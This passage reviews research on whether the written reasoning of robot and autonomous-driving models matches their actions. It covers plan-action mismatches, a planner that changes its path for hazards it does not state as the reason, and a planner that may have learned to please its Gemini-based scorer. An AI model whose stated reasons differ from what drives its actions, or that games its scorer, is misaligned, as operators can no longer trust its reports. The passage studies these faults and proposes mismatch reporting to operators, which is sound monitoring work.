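A robot can write a correct plan and then fail to follow it. In one example from *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a robot wrote that it needed to pick up the soup and then grasped the cream cheese. On familiar tasks in one of their datasets, the written plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements. To address this, they generate several possible movements, simulate the outcome of each, and have another model pick the one that best fits the plan. This improved performance by up to 15% over earlier methods on tasks that combined learned skills in new ways. The method requires a simulator that predicts outcomes well, which would be hard to provide for a vehicle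 in unknown surroundings.

*Fast ECoT* (2025) tests whether a model's movement depends on its written reasoning. The test makes the model act after only part of its reasoning and compares that movement with the one it makes after all of it. A large difference suggests that the remaining text mattered. The difference was notably small when the model acted before writing anything, which suggests that the reasoning as a whole changed the movement little. The researchers attribute this to starting from a model trained to act without reasoning.

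Changing the text gives stronger evidence of whether it affects the robot's movements. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot an instruction that named the wrong object, but supplied the reasoning it would have written for the right one. The correct reasoning raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points, but the rate was still 38.0 points lower than with a correct instruction. The text therefore had a large effect on the movements, but the instruction also influenced them directly. They tested only one model on ten tasks, chosen because the scene alone did not reveal the goal.

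*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studies models that plan a car's path. It distinguishes reasoning that improves the driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its path. In 200 examples from an existing model, further training often improved the path even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

They then trained their own planner and checked five links in its written reasoning: whether the description fits the scene, whether the justification follows from the description, whether the chosen manoeuvre follows from the justification, and whether the path fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. For example, a planner that writes that it should slow down and then speeds up breaks the last link. These are the results on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany:

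| What the training rewarded | All five links consistent | Path fits the justification | Path error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond imitating examples | 27.7% | 43.2% | 6.12 |
| An accurate path | 43.4% | 59.1% | 4.17 |
| Reasoning similar to an expert's | 57.5% | 64.8% | 4.28 |
| An accurate path and consistent links | 61.4% | 71.1% | 4.32 |

Even the most consistent planner broke at least one link in more than a third of the scenes. Its lead may also be partly an artefact of the scoring, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the results and its judgements were also used to train the program that rewarded consistency. The planner may therefore have learned to produce what Gemini scores highly. On a sample of 100, Gemini's judgements matched those of the majority of human judges 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link.

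The researchers also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their planner recognised the hazard and changed its path accordingly in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for the existing driving model. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is between about five scenes and three, so it could easily be due to chance. When reasoning and path were scored separately, the reasoning responded to the hazard in 18.2% of cases for their planner and 16.9% for the existing model, while the path responded in 31.8% and 15.4%. Their planner therefore often reacted to a hazard without giving it as the reason.

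Foutter and colleagues point out that consistency is necessary for faithful reasoning but does not prove it. A planner could brake because the car ahead has stopped but write that the traffic light is red. If the light is red, all five links hold, even though the stated reason had no effect on the braking. To detect this, a researcher would have to change the light to green and see whether the car still brakes.

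A conversational agent could use such text without assuming that it is faithful. It could save each written step, compare it with what the robot then did, and report any mismatch to the operator, such as "It planned to pick up the soup but picked up the cream cheese." The operator would know immediately that something had gone wrong, but neither the text nor the comparison would explain why the robot reached for the wrong item.
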